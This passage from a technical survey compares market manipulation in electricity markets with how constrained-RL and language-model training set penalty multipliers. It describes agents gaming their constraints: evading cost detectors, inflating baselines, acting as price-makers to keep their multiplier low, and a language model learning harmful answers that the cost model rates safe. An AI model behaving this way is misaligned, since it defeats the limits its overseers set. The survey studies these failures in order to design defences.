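where d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point (the KL divergence), and α and β are fitted constants. The true score peaks when log d = α/β − 1. Only the reference model, which played no part in training, made the turning point visible.

For an agent, the warning sign would be a measured cost that stays at the limit while the held-out cost rises. The held-out measure should use a different kind of sensor, since Gupta and Jenner's models could evade unseen detectors of the same type. For example, a force sensor in the hazard would be a better check on a camera than a second camera. The designer also has to avoid using the held-out measure to choose among training runs, because picking the best of 50 runs by held-out cost favours runs that exploit the measure's errors, even though no gradient passes through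 it.

#### Limits set from outside

If a designer sets the limit from an agent's own record, an agent that starts out worse gets more room to cause harm, even without any manipulation. Suppose the limit is 40% of the contacts that the untrained agent makes. An agent that makes 65 contacts gets a limit of 26, but a clumsier one that makes 100 gets a limit of 40.

If the baseline comes from the episode being scored, ordinary training will inflate it. Suppose an agent earns a bonus of λ for each contact below the number that its first 200 steps predict for the remaining 800. Each extra contact in those first 200 steps raises the prediction by four and the bonus by 4λ. After the penalty of λ for the contact itself, the agent still gains 3λ. Setting the limit in advance, based on an acceptable level of harm or on the record of an agent that is not in training, removes this incentive.

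### Verdicts

| Remedy | Verdict for agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nonces in the signal | Not transferable | They detect a dishonest messenger, but cannot show harm that a sensor never saw |
| Declared congestion, as in re-ECN and ConEx | Not transferable | An agent in training does not declare its own cost to others on a shared path |
| Higher minimum offers | Not transferable | They refresh a baseline that a fixed limit does not need |
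| Cost records the agent cannot edit | Supported only by argument | They prevent false entries but leave blind spots |
| More accurate detectors and a pull towards the original model | Tested in agents | Both led to honest language models where weaker settings led to evasion |
| Random audits that charge for hidden violations | Supported only by argument | The evidence comes from grids, and each audit can be expensive |
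| A held-out measure | Tested in agents | It exposed overoptimised reward models in language-model training, but does not prevent exploitation |
| Limits independent of the agent's past behaviour | Supported only by argument | The evidence comes from inflated electricity baselines |

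## Agents that can move the price in their own favour

A participant that can influence the price it faces can make that price wrong even when the measurements are accurate. The convergence proofs for dual ascent assume that participants are price-takers, such as Low and Lapsley's senders, which ignore how their rates will affect the next price. A price-maker predicts how its own behaviour will move the price and exploits that effect. The distinction hardly matters for one sender among thousands, but it can matter a great deal when there are only two senders, or a single power plant.

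### A bounded loss on a shared link

Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, worked out how much a link can lose when its users are price-makers. They used Kelly's scheme, in which users' payments set the price and divide up the capacity. A price-taker raises its payment until one more unit of capacity is worth exactly the price. A price-maker stops sooner, because a higher payment also raises the price of the units it already has. If it holds a share s of the link and one more unit is worth U′ to it, its best payment satisfies

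U′ × (1 − s) = price

On the example link of capacity 10, the price drops from 0.2 to 0.1 if both senders have logarithmic benefits and act as price-makers. Each still gets 5 units, so the link is used just as well and only the payments change.

Some benefit is lost when the senders value the link differently. Suppose sender A gains 1 from every unit and sender B gains 0.5. The best division gives A all 10 units, for a total benefit of 10. When both senders allow for their own effect on the price, A gets 6.7 units and B gets 3.3, and the total is 8.3. If a crowd of small senders, each gaining 0.5 per unit, replaces B, A gets only 5 units and the total falls to 7.5.

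That loss of a quarter is the worst that can happen. Johari and Tsitsiklis show that straight-line benefits and many small rivals make the loss largest. If the keenest user gains 1 per unit and holds a share s, the price is 1 − s, and each small rival must value a unit at about the same amount. The total benefit, as a fraction of the best possible, is then

s + (1 − s)²

which is smallest at s = ½, where it equals ¾.

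The theorem assumes that each user's benefit rises smoothly with its rate, that each extra unit is worth no more than the one before, and that the benefit of sending nothing is not negative. Logarithmic benefits fail the last condition. There must also be at least two users, because a lone user gets the entire link for any payment above zero and can always gain by paying less, so no equilibrium exists. The bound extends to networks if users bid separately for each link and can request free capacity on links where nobody else pays.

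*A Scalable Network Resource Allocation Mechanism With Bounded Efficiency Loss* (2006), by the same two researchers, describes a different pricing scheme whose efficiency loss is at most a third when each link's marginal cost follows a straight line. In Kelly's scheme, the loss stays small partly because the network always gives out its whole capacity. Users can bid too little, but they cannot take capacity off the market the way a power plant's owner can.

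### A plant the town cannot do without

The town behind the full line depends on the local plant for 50 of its 150 MW. Suppose the plant's offer of $50 per megawatt-hour was its true cost, and its owner now asks for $1,000. The operator still has to buy from it, so the price in the town rises to $1,000 and the line's shadow price from $30 to $980. Each hour, the town pays $150,000 for its power instead of $7,500, and the plant makes a profit of $47,500 instead of nothing. With the $2,000 penalty factor from the earlier example, the owner could have asked for almost $2,020 before the software would overload the line instead.

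Both plants still produce the same amount, so the real cost of generation stays at $4,500 an hour. The owner has taken money from the town, but nothing is wasted until customers react to the price. Suppose a factory uses 20 of the town's 150 MW and shuts down when the price passes $300. If the owner asked for $300, the factory would stay open and the owner would earn $12,500 an hour. If the owner asked for $1,000, it would sell only 30 MW but earn $28,500 an hour. The factory would then go without power that was worth $300 to it and would have cost $50 to produce, a loss of $5,000 an hour.

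Johari and Tsitsiklis's bound applies to users who compete for a fixed supply. It does not cover this case, in which one seller controls the part of the supply that the town cannot replace.

### Congestion that existed only on paper

During California's energy crisis of 2000 and 2001, traders found that they could profit from a line's price without owning a plant behind it. The grid operator charged for using congested lines and paid companies that relieved the congestion. It relied on schedules that companies submitted in advance, stating how much power they would send and where.

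In the town example, the line has spare capacity on a day when the town needs only 80 MW. A trader schedules another 40 MW for nonexistent customers in the town, which brings the scheduled flow to 120 MW. The operator sees an overload of 20 MW and offers $30 an hour for each megawatt of relief. The trader cancels half of its false schedule and collects $600 an hour.

Another scheme, which Enron's traders called Death Star, used existing congestion. The traders scheduled power against the main flow on a full line and collected the payment for relieving congestion. They also scheduled the same power back to its starting point over lines that the operator did not control. The two schedules cancelled out, so the full line carried as much power as before.

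The Washington Times (2003) reported that federal investigators learned of these methods from an internal Enron memo, which described sham transactions and attempts to create congestion. A shortage of hydropower in the Northwest had made the market easier to exploit. Regulators capped wholesale prices across the West in June 2001, and the crisis soon ended.

The investigators put much of the blame on the rules. According to FERC's summary of the findings, *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003), attempts at manipulation would not have succeeded without the underlying faults in the market. One fault, identified in Oren's *Comments on the FERC SMD NOPR* (2002), was that California's power exchange calculated day-ahead prices from schedules that ignored some known line limits, so companies could schedule flows that the grid could never carry. As with the inflated baselines of the paper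 mill and Linde, the operator paid for a change from a starting point that the participant had chosen.

### Make-whole payments at JP Morgan

A later case in California involved uplift, the side payment that covers costs the market price does not. There, it ensures that a plant the operator has called on recovers at least the costs of starting up and running at minimum output. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013) describes a flaw in the payment formula, which the operator discovered in 2011. Certain bidding practices made the flaw worse, and the operator expected to recover $52 million in overpayments.

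JP Morgan's energy trading unit controlled old, inefficient plants that the market seldom needed. JD Supra's *FERC Approves Enforcement Settlement Regarding California Bidding Practices* explains that the company made loss-making offers in the day-ahead market because it expected them to lead to dispatch instructions that qualified for make-whole payments. Some of the offers were negative, according to Troutman's *JPMorgan Settles FERC Manipulation Allegations for $410 Million* (2013), and the company used other strategies to seek high payments while plants changed their output.

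Suppose a plant costs $50 per megawatt-hour to run, the market price is $30, and the make-whole rule guarantees the plant $100. An offer at its true cost would leave the plant idle, so the owner offers to pay $30 to run. The software selects this offer, and the owner receives the $30 market price plus a $70 make-whole payment. The owner earns a profit of $50 per megawatt-hour, although a cheaper plant could have produced the power.

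In July 2013, FERC approved a $410 million settlement with a JP Morgan unit over trading in California and the Midwest between September 2010 and November 2012. The unit agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and return $125 million in profits (Mondo Visione, *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, JP Morgan Unit Agree To $410 Million*, 2013). JD Supra points out that the offers seemed to comply with the market's written rules. FERC still treated them as fraud under a general ban on manipulation.

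A training loop has no such general ban, so if its formula rewards an agent for creating a problem and then solving it, training will reinforce that behaviour.

### Losing on one trade to win on another

A trader can also lose money on purpose in one market to change a price that matters more to it elsewhere. Oren gives an example of two points joined by a 1,000 MW line. Customers at the first point need 900 MW, all of which the line can carry. Power costs $80 to produce at the first point and $40 at the second, so the price is $40 at both.

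A trader holds financial rights to 400 MW of the line, which pay the difference in price between its two ends and so are worthless while the prices are equal. The day before delivery, the trader places virtual bids, with no plant or customer behind them, to supply 200 MW at the cheap end and buy 200 MW at the expensive end. These bring the planned flow to 1,100 MW, which fills the line, and the price at the expensive end jumps to $80. The trader loses $8,000 an hour on the virtual bids but collects $16,000 an hour from the rights. On the day of delivery, the virtual bids disappear and the line has room again, so closing the position costs nothing.

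A trader who has to pay for congestion can instead bid to lower its price. In Oren's second example, virtual bids against the flow cost a trader $4,000 and save it $12,000 in congestion charges. The two kinds of trader will not simply cancel each other out, because a line is either full or not, so its price jumps between zero and $40 with no value in between where they could settle.

Oren proposed leaving virtual bids out of the calculation of day-ahead prices, or paying out transmission rights at real-time prices. PJM instead made holders give up their gains if the congestion did not appear in real time, which Oren considered heavy-handed. The problem continued in other markets. In February 2014, FERC settled an investigation into whether Louis Dreyfus Energy Services had manipulated the Midwestern market through virtual trades and transmission rights.

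### Tests for market power

Before accepting offers, operators check for plants like the one in the town. A supplier is pivotal if the others cannot meet demand on their own. Many operators use a stricter test, the three-pivotal-supplier test, which removes three suppliers at once because a few owners can raise prices together without any agreement. If a town needs 50 MW and has five separately owned local plants of 20 MW each, removing any three leaves 40 MW, and the town fails the test. With a sixth such plant, 60 MW would remain and the town would pass.

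When a local market fails, the operator can replace a plant's high offer with an estimate of the plant's cost. Capping the town plant's offer at $50 brings the line's shadow price back to $30.

Whether a plant is pivotal can change from hour to hour. The town's plant has no power over the price when demand is 80 MW, but it has a great deal at 150 MW. California's operator therefore proposed to test each full line again as conditions changed. Three members of its market surveillance committee, Bushnell, Harvey and Hobbs (2011), supported the plan in *Opinion on Local Market Power Mitigation and Dynamic Competitive Path Assessment*. Under the plan, the software first runs the market with the original offers to find the full lines. It then tests whether three suppliers could make the flow on each line impossible to manage. Finally, it estimates what prices would be without congestion on the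 lines that failed, and uses these prices as a floor when it lowers offers.

In real time, the test has to use a forecast made shortly before dispatch. Past data showed that the forecast would miss about 10% of the full lines, and about 15% of the lines it flagged would turn out not to be full. Also testing lines at 97.5% of their limit would reduce the misses slightly, but about a third of the flagged lines would then be false alarms.

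Caps at cost also give owners less reason to reduce their costs, because owners are paid according to those costs. Bushnell and colleagues cite an earlier committee report that warned against relying too heavily on such caps for this reason.

Recent evidence from PJM suggests that the tests work but have gaps. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) describes the structure of local energy markets as uncompetitive, because a few owners control the supply behind each full line, but rates the results as competitive because of the three-supplier test and offer caps. Owners who fail the test can still raise prices, both through the way the rules define their costs and by declaring that their plants cannot run flexibly.

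PJM has no equivalent protection for its energy market as a whole, although the whole day-ahead market was uncompetitive on 95.3% of days in 2025 by a pivotal-supplier test. The average price rose by $16.99 per megawatt-hour that year. Monitoring Analytics attributes $1.20 of the rise to market power and $9.94 to fuel and similar costs.

#### Hogan's stand-alone test

Pivotal-supplier tests examine the structure of a market, but a regulator who suspects manipulation has to judge a particular trade. An effect on the price does not prove manipulation, since almost every trade has one. Hogan (2012), in *Multiple Market-Clearing Prices, Electricity Market Design and Price Manipulation*, proposes checking whether the trade would at least break even on its own at the market price. If it would, Hogan considers it efficient, regardless of its effect on the trader's other contracts.

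The virtual bids in Oren's example fail the test because they lose $8,000 an hour before the rights pay anything. Plants that hold back supply also fail the test. The town's plant asks for $1,000, so it loses the factory as a customer and sells 30 MW instead of 50. At that price it would profit from selling the other 20 MW, since they cost only $50 per megawatt-hour to produce.

The test is harder to apply when several prices are valid. Hogan describes a connection called Silver Peak, where California could export power but not import it. With illustrative offers, any price there between $15 and $40 would clear the market. The operator's software chose $15, but even a small export would have raised the price to $40. A trader exporting power worth $25 would therefore expect a profit at $15 but lose money at $40. Hogan would fail a trade only if it loses money at every valid price.

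To prove manipulation, Hogan asks for evidence of intent, persistence and profits elsewhere as well as a failed test, and accepts that regulators must use judgement about overheads and risk. A trade that earns one dollar by itself passes the test, however much it adds to the value of a linked contract. Hogan accepts this because a stricter rule would discourage ordinary hedging.

### Bidders that learn to move a multiplier

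The experiments closest to agent training use simulated bidders. *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2025; revised July 2026) studies a planner that gives one item, such as an hour on a computer cluster, to one of several agents in each of T rounds. Each agent alone knows how much the item is worth to it, between 0 and 1. Giving an agent the item uses a known amount of a limited resource, such as energy, and total use must stay within a budget.

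The usual method is dual ascent or something similar. The planner asks every agent for its value, subtracts λ times the resource the agent would use, and gives the item to the agent with the highest result. It then updates λ from the amount used. An agent can gain from a false report by winning an item it should not have won, or by changing λ for later rounds. For example, it can underreport its value now so that the resource looks plentiful and λ falls.

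#### Three changes to the method

Dai and colleagues use a separate remedy for each part of the problem:

- The winner pays for the resource it uses, plus the highest adjusted report among the other agents. Suppose λ is 0.4, and two agents report values of 0.9 and 0.7 and would use 0.5 and 0.2 units. Their adjusted reports are 0.7 and 0.62, so the first agent wins and pays 0.2 + 0.62 = 0.82. Its own report decides whether it wins but not what it pays, so it gains nothing in that round by lying.
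- The planner holds λ constant for a block of rounds. A false report can then affect the price only in the next block, and the agents in the model care less about later rounds than about the present.
- In a few randomly chosen rounds, the planner offers the item to a random agent at a random price and uses the agent's report to accept or refuse. An agent that exaggerates may have to pay more than the item is worth to it, and one that understates its value may miss a bargain.

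The proof compares what an agent can gain and lose by lying. With K agents and blocks of E rounds, an agent that misreports by m loses at least m²/(2KE) on average, because of the random offers. If the agent values each round at γ times the one before it, and n rounds remain in the block, it can gain at most γⁿ/(1 − γ) from a better price later. If the blocks are long enough, a substantial lie can therefore be worthwhile only near the end of one.

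With five agents and γ = 0.9, this comparison begins to rule out lies of size 1/E only when a block has about 194 rounds. The simpler version of the method uses blocks of T^(1/3) rounds, so the whole run would need about 7 million rounds. Dai and colleagues prove only that an equilibrium with nearly truthful reports exists, and learning agents might not find it.

#### What truthful reports cost the planner

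The planner's regret is how much less total value it achieves than the best it could have achieved by knowing every value in advance. With truthful agents, the lowest regret that any method can guarantee over T rounds grows as √T. Holding λ constant slows the planner's learning, and for a general-purpose update rule this raises the growth to T^(2/3). Dai and colleagues call the gap between these two rates the "price of incentives". With T^(2/3) growth, ten times as many rounds reduce the average regret per round by 54%, compared with 68% with √T growth.

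The second version returns to √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Because most past reports are nearly truthful, the planner can use them to predict how much of the resource agents would use at a new price. The price and the prediction depend on each other, so the planner searches for a pair that is consistent. Both versions never exceed the budget, because the planner refuses any allocation that might do so.

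#### Results with learning agents

In the simulations, each agent used a small neural network to learn what to report. The network's inputs were the agent's own value, the current λ and how much of the game had passed. The agents played the same 1,000-round game 1,000 times. The table compares the simpler version of the new method with whichever of two ordinary methods did better on each measure. Welfare is the total value as a share of the best possible total. The correlation between values and reports would be 1 if a higher value always led to a higher report.

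| Setting | Welfare, ordinary | Welfare, new | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several scarce resources | 67.8% | 85.0% | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| Agents available at random | 59.0% | 85.5% | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Balance between two groups | 82.0% | 89.3% | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Higher values use more resources | 53.0% | 81.3% | −0.09 | 0.69 |
| Several items per round | 69.8% | 88.9% | 0.40 | 0.70 |

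Most of these large gains probably have little to do with agents moving λ. The ordinary methods charge nothing, so an agent that wants the item has a reason to exaggerate even if λ never changes. A further test, in the setting with two groups, separates the effects. Adding only the payments to the ordinary method gave the highest welfare, at 92.6%. Also holding λ constant reduced it to 90.7%, and the full method reached 89.3%.

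The full method made reports more truthful. The correlation rose from 0.30 with payments alone to 0.34, and the share of rounds in which the right agent won the item at the current price rose from 45.9% to 53.5%. But in this setting, protecting against price manipulation reduced welfare slightly more than the manipulation itself did.

The second version of the method improved welfare by 2 to 4 percentage points in three of four settings. It did worse in the two-group setting, where a small change in price switched many allocations at once and the search for a consistent price often failed. Each update also took 31 to 173 milliseconds, compared with about one millisecond for the simpler version.

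### When a trained agent is a price-maker

A standard policy gradient method makes an agent a price-taker. It estimates how a small change in the policy would affect reward minus λ times cost, with the multiplier λ (the price) held fixed. A more careful policy can lead to a lower λ in the next batch, but the gradient leaves out this effect, so training doesn't teach the agent to influence the price on purpose.

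#### An objective that spans several updates

This changes if the agent's objective covers later values of the multiplier. Suppose the example agent learns to maximise its results over many updates and gives each update β times the weight of the one before. With a step size of η, one more contact now raises λ by η at every later update. If the agent makes C contacts each time, it behaves as though the price were

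λ + η × C × β/(1 − β)

The multiplier is steady only when the agent makes exactly 25 contacts, which requires the total to equal 1. With η = 0.01 and β = 0.5, the second term is 0.25, so the multiplier settles at 0.75. The agent still meets its limit, but the multiplier is a quarter below the shadow price. If the designer freezes λ at 0.75 and continues training, the agent's contacts no longer raise the price it will face later, so it increases them to 35. An agent that can tell when a run is about to end has the same reason to make 35 contacts in the last batch.

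Hogan's test has a close parallel here. At a price of 0.75, a price-taker would make 35 contacts, so this agent is giving up ten contacts that are each worth more to it than the price. Freezing the multiplier and continuing training would reveal this, provided the policy had fully adapted before the freeze.

Holding λ constant for longer also works in this example. If λ changes only once every five batches, based on their average cost, it settles at about 0.98. Designers already leave long gaps between multiplier updates to deal with delay. To prevent price-making as well, those gaps should be long compared with the agent's planning horizon.

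#### A multiplier the agent can see

An agent that observes λ can learn to act differently at different values of it, as the simulated bidders did, but observing λ doesn't by itself make the agent a price-maker. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues included the multipliers in their patrolling agent's observations, but trained it to do its best at each fixed value. The risk would arise if such an agent continued training while its own behaviour moved the multipliers and its objective spanned those changes. Hiding λ makes it harder to exploit, although an agent with memory could still estimate it from the penalties it receives.

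#### Several agents under one limit

Suppose two copies of the example agent share a limit of 50 contacts. At λ = 1, each makes 25 contacts and loses 20 units of reward. If agent A makes 45 contacts whatever the price, λ has to rise to 1.5 to bring agent B down to 5. A then loses 5 units of reward and B loses 45, so their combined loss rises from 40 to 50.

A does not gain from this once the charge is included. The charge for its contacts is 67.5 instead of 25, so training on the full objective would discourage this behaviour. But published results often compare agents by reward alone, and a designer who did the same would pick A and might copy its policy.

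A pivotal-supplier test could warn of this problem when agents share a limit. If A ignored the price and made 65 contacts, the total would exceed 50 even if B made none, so A is pivotal. The test is not useful for a single agent, which is always pivotal for its own limit.

#### What the evidence supports

Simulated learners can misreport when they face a price that reacts to them. Dai and colleagues' bidders saw λ, shared limits with one another and had goals that covered many price updates, so the results do not show which of these conditions matters most. The bidders could also lie about their private values, whereas a designer can read an agent's reward directly. A robot trained under a safety limit might learn to keep its own multiplier low, but this is a conjecture, and the modest effect in the two-group test is a reason not to assume that the robot's effect would be large.

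The payments and random offers depend on features that ordinary training lacks. The payments need something the participants value and rivals whose reports can set the amount. Random offers punish false reports and caps limit what participants can offer, but an agent under a Lagrangian penalty does not report anything, so neither can be applied.

### Verdicts

| Remedy | Verdict for agents | Reason |
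|---|---|---|
| Pivotal-supplier test, repeated for each constraint | Not transferable to a single agent | It needs identifiable rivals, which exist only when several agents share a limit |
| Offer caps at cost | Not transferable | An agent in training makes no offer |
| Leaving some bids out of the price calculation | Not transferable | The agent's own cost has to move its multiplier |
| Stand-alone profitability test | Supported only by argument | Training with the multiplier frozen would show whether the agent had been holding back |
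| Payments based on rivals' reports | Not transferable | They need money, or something like it, and rivals |
| Random offers | Not transferable | They punish false reports, and the agent makes none |
| Multiplier held constant for longer than the agent's horizon | Supported only by argument | The evidence on price-making comes from simulated bidders |
| Multiplier hidden from the agent | Supported only by argument | An agent with memory may still be able to estimate it |

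## Multipliers in language-model training

Most of the agents so far have been simulated robots. When the agent is a language model, an episode is usually one answer to one prompt. The constraint cost might be the harm in an answer, its length, or how far training has moved the model from its original version. The rules for updating the multiplier are mostly familiar, but the training around them and the evidence that they work are different.

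### The penalty on drift

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. The reward came from a second network trained on human comparisons. A model that only maximised this reward would drift into incoherent text, so they subtracted a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original model. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes drifted by quite different amounts. In some experiments they therefore chose a target for the drift and let β find its own level:

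e = (drift − target) / target, held between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

Here β is the multiplier and the target is the limit. The rule's corrections accumulate in β, so it is an integral controller acting on the logarithm of β, although Ziegler and colleagues call it a proportional controller. It therefore has no more damping than plain dual ascent. Each update changes β by at most 2%, so a starting value ten times too low takes at least 117 updates to correct.

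Later users had trouble with this kind of control. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), reward began to fall midway through a run because the model had drifted so far that the penalty dominated the reward. A multiplier that reacts too late would produce this pattern. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) describes discarding any run that ended with a divergence above 20, because large drift tended to come with repetitive text that exploited the reward. Adaptive coefficients are still in use, but the one in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) follows the sign of the reward signal and has no drift target.

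### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually combines everything that people want from an answer into one reward. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated helpfulness from harm. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harm, and also labelled each answer safe or harmful. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harm rankings and labels trained a cost model whose output is above zero for answers it classifies as harmful and below zero for the rest.

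Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint so that every answer had to have a cost of zero or less. They found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and limited the average cost instead. With J as the excess of a moving average of the cost over its limit, the multiplier follows

new λ = λ × exp(α × λ × J)

The same learning rate α changes a small multiplier much less than a large one. With α = 0.04 and an excess of 2, one update adds 0.083 to a multiplier of 1 but only 0.0008 to a multiplier of 0.1. PIE, the router controller, also uses smaller gains at low prices, because senders are then more sensitive to price changes. The language model is also more sensitive at low multipliers, because training divides the objective by 1 + λ, which makes the weight on cost λ/(1 + λ). But it is only about three times as sensitive at 0.1 as at 1, while the update is a hundred times smaller.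 A multiplier that has decayed during a long safe stretch would therefore respond slowly to a new problem.

Training started from Alpaca-7B and went through three rounds, each with newly trained reward and cost models:

| Round | Limit on average cost | Starting λ | α | Cost model's accuracy on safety labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 95.6% |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 84.5% |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 0.04 | 85.9% |

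On the evaluation prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. These gains can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because researchers also attacked the model before the second and third rounds and added the successful attack prompts to its training.

Dai and colleagues plot the multiplier λ and the average cost for the first round and note that λ falls once the model meets its limit. They do not measure overshoot or test for oscillation. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same multiplier rule and moving average for models that also take images.

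### Group-relative training can distort the price

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to each prompt and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. This removes the need for a critic, but the division can interfere with a multiplier.

Suppose all eight answers to a prompt are wrong and differ only in length. Their combined scores then differ only by λ times the length penalty, so the standard deviation is also proportional to λ, and dividing by it cancels λ. Training therefore pushes the model towards shorter answers as strongly at λ = 0.001 as at λ = 1.

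Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) analysed this distortion in general in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. When training combines reward and costs before standardising them, changing one multiplier also changes the effective weights of the reward and the other constraints. They instead standardise each part separately and then combine the results. They acknowledge that this does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian objective, so the multiplier is no longer a shadow price in the original units.

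Each constraint measures the share of episodes that break a rule, so a designer can write the limit as a percentage. The multipliers and the weight on reward add up to one. In a small grid world with limits of 1% on stepping in lava and on running low on battery, combining first drove both rates almost to zero and kept them there. Combining afterwards made learning steadier and let the rates rise towards the 1% limit.

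They also trained a three-billion-parameter model to drive, with limits of 1% on at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction. When training combined the parts before standardising them, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but the model still missed the target. When training standardised them separately, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps. Around step 2,500, the collision multiplier rose sharply because collisions had become more common. On difficult real scenes, the final model avoided at-fault collisions 95.7% of the time and stayed in the drivable area 92.8% of the time, both short of the 99% that the limits required.

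Other versions keep the multiplier update simple. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) applies constrained GRPO to clinical agents and updates a separate multiplier for each constraint by plain dual ascent. *AP-GRPO* (2026), which reconstructs impaired speech, keeps a term for the constrained quantity in the reward, so the model still learns from that quantity when the multiplier is zero.

### A collapse that the final results hide

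Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, limit the average number of tokens in an answer. With average length L and budget B, their rule is

new λ = min(Λ, max(0, λ + η × (L/B − 1)))

where Λ is a cap. They first charged each answer λ × (length/B − 1), as the Lagrangian prescribes. On a small mathematics model with a budget of 550 tokens, the average answer shrank to fewer than ten tokens and accuracy fell from 40% to 8%. The model later recovered, and its final accuracy was 37.2%, the same as in the run with their improved method. A table of final results would show nothing wrong.

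Liu and colleagues blame the linear penalty, which favours shorter answers even when they are already within the budget. They also combined reward and cost before standardising, so λ cancelled in GRPO, which probably made the problem worse. They fix this by penalising only the tokens above the budget, while still updating the multiplier from the plain average.

With this change and a budget of 2,000 tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used 52% fewer tokens on four mathematics tests, while its accuracy fell only from 51.1% to 50.3%. It still averaged 2,462 tokens on those tests, because the budget applied to the training prompts and some test problems were harder.

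### A token budget, update by update

Suppose users will accept an average of 2,000 tokens per answer and the untrained model writes 3,600. These numbers are illustrative.

- **Margin.** The final test will use 100 answers. If their lengths have a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens, the standard error is 100. A margin of two standard errors gives a training budget of 1,800.
- **Cap.** Liu and colleagues set Λ = B/(longest permitted answer − B), so that a correct answer of any length scores at least as well as a wrong one within the budget. If training cuts answers off at 4,800 tokens, Λ is 1,800/3,000 = 0.6.
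- **Step size.** Let the average length be 3,600 − 4,500λ, which meets the budget at λ = 0.4. Each unit of λ changes L/B by 2.5. Liu and colleagues' convergence theorem then allows a step size of up to 1/2.5 = 0.4, which is a loop gain of 1.

If the model adapts fully before each update, half the permitted step size works well and twice the permitted step size never settles:

| Update | λ with η = 0.2 | Average length | λ with η = 0.8 | Average length |
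|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3,600 | 0 | 3,600 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 2,700 | 0.6 | 900 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2,250 | 0.2 | 2,700 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 2,025 | 0.6 | 900 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 1,913 | 0.2 | 2,700 |

The lengths in the last column average 1,800 over each cycle, exactly on budget.

A real model adapts more slowly. If it closes a tenth of the gap at each update, a step size of 0.2 drives λ to its cap and the average length falls to 1,500 tokens. Without the cap, it would fall below 1,000. The length then rebounds to about 1,940, which is within the margin. The earlier rule for slow policies (loop gain times response time of at most 1/4) gives a step size of 0.01. This avoids the dip, but the average takes about 75 updates to fall below 2,000.

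Liu and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of a real model's sensitivity. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the test average was 2,897 tokens at a fixed multiplier of 0.01 and 1,528 at 0.05. L/B therefore fell by about 34 per unit of λ, so the theorem's limit would be about 0.03. Step sizes of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01 all produced similar final lengths and accuracy. They write that length quickly fell under the budget and stayed near it once training had stabilised, but they give no figure for the first dip and did not measure how long the model took to respond.

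### Budgets for tools and time

*CLAUSE* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains three small controllers that search a database of linked facts and choose evidence for a language model to read. It limits how much the controllers change the working set of facts, how many steps they take (a stand-in for latency) and how many tokens they select. Each limit has its own multiplier, updated by dual ascent, optionally with PID control. At test time, an operator can set hard caps on these resources or fix their prices.

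In a test with limits on two of the resources, only 34% of the results were feasible, compared with 12% without multipliers. Average latency cost was 0.738, above its budget of 0.7, so dual ascent would have kept raising the latency multiplier. Zhao and colleagues interpret the final multipliers, at 0.004, as a sign of strong constraint learning because they were higher than a rival method's. But since the limit was still exceeded, the values could equally mean that the multipliers had not risen far enough. The discussion of results does not cover oscillation.

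Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained agents to work under many budgets. The prompt states the total budget and what remains of it at every turn. A single multiplier for all budgets would let an agent overspend on tight ones and compensate on generous ones. For example, an agent that takes 15 steps when allowed 10, and 35 when allowed 40, meets the average limit of 25 but exceeds every tight budget. Two of their methods therefore learn a separate, capped multiplier for each training budget.

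### What robot benchmarks leave out

Language-model runs can be short. Liu and colleagues trained for between 150 and 500 steps, while the longest Safety Gym runs had about 3,000 multiplier updates. With a step size of 0.002, λ rises by only 0.3 in 150 updates if the model's answers stay at twice the budget. The starting value of λ therefore matters more than in a long run, and training may end before it is clear whether a violation is permanent or just slow to settle. The driving experiment trained for longer.

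Harm is also harder to measure than contacts with hazards. The cost models in the last two rounds of Safe RLHF misclassified about one answer in seven, and a language model can learn during training to give harmful answers that the cost model classifies as safe. Dai and colleagues retrained the cost model on newer answers in each round and used human labels for the final measurement.

A limit on the average leaves rare prompts unprotected, because safe answers can offset harmful ones, as careful episodes did for the robots. With a 1% limit on the share of harmful answers, a model could give a harmful answer to every prompt about one dangerous subject and still meet the limit, if those prompts made up no more than 1% of training.

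Giving each subject its own limit would help, but it would make the measurements very noisy. A batch of 1,000 prompts contains about ten from a subject that makes up 1% of the total. With eight answers to each prompt, the estimate of a true 1% violation rate has a standard error of at least 1.1 percentage points, which is more than the limit. The designer could include more prompts on that subject or average over many batches, though averaging adds delay.

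Other researchers have changed the constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two such methods. HC-RLHF requires a high-confidence guarantee of safety, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method adjusts the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text, without changing the model's weights.

### Fixed penalties or explicit limits

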